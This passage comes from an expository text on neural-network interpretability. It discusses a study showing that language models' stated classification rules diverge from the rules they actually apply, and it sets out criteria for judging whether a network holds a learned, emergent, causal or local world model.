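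How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a network needs only a variable that has predictable effects when changed, and there may be several. Claiming that the network follows one algorithm and not another requires ruling out the alternatives. Otherwise, one can claim only what the successful explanations have in common, which in the example of the two counts is that the network counts.

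### Using a rule without being able to state it

We could also try asking a language model what rule it is following. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested how well a model's answers agree with its predictions. They described objects by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled the objects by a hidden rule, such as "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low or medium". The models saw 100 or 200 labelled objects. Liu and colleagues had checked that these were enough to identify the rule, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to ambiguity in the examples.

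The four models, open systems released in 2024 and early 2025, correctly labelled between 67% and 83% of new objects. When Liu and colleagues applied the models' stated rules instead, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model identified exactly the right set of attributes. The models usually listed nearly all the attributes, although at most four mattered. Applying the stated rules reversed about a third of the models' correct predictions.

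Liu and colleagues also produced the opposite result by training a smaller model to state the rules. On one family of rules, it stated them correctly 96% of the time, but its accuracy in labelling new objects fell from 64% to 50%. When they trained it on both tasks together, it got 97% of rules and 98% of labels right.

Stating a rule and using it are therefore separate abilities, and a model's account of its rule is weak evidence about how it makes predictions. A model that states the wrong rule may still use the correct one in a form it can't state. But with accuracy of 83% at best, the models may not have been following the correct rule at all. Liu and colleagues intervened only on the prompts, for example by telling the models which attributes mattered, so their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Distinguishing them would require looking for the relevant attributes in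 the activations and changing them.

### Criteria for a world model

Li and colleagues' basic requirement is that a simple function of the activations recovers a simplified description of the world, and they add several of these tests to it. The description must be a simple function of the world, or at least one that people can understand. Researchers should choose in advance which functions count as simple.

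They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so finding these facts in a language model's activations doesn't show that the network worked them out. For Mess3, a sum of separate corrections for each token approximates the belief fairly well, at least when the tokens are noisy. This sum is a linear function of the input, so a linear function of the tokens would be a more demanding baseline than an untrained network.

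A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output computes it either. The Mess3 beliefs fail this condition if we take the output to be the next-token probabilities, since each belief is an affine function of them. The beliefs in the Random-Random-XOR network are a better candidate, because many different beliefs have the same next-token probabilities.

A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. The sentiment neuron meets this condition, since setting it changes the tone of the text, but it doesn't determine the next character. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. They think this may be achievable for networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT.

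They also allow for *local* world models, which apply only to some inputs. In one study they cite, a language model tracked the state of a small world as it read a series of actions, but there was no evidence that it used this representation for text on other subjects. They suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also expect the conditions to hold only approximately, because networks may combine a world model with unrelated rules of thumb.

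The definition requires a network to represent the current state of the world, but not to predict the effects of actions. It also doesn't select one description from a set of linearly equivalent ones. If a linear function of the activations gives the beliefs of one model in the 0.7 chain's square, another linear function gives the beliefs of any other model there. The tests on activations, inputs and outputs therefore give the same result for all of these models, and we could favour one only by choosing which descriptions of the world count as simple.
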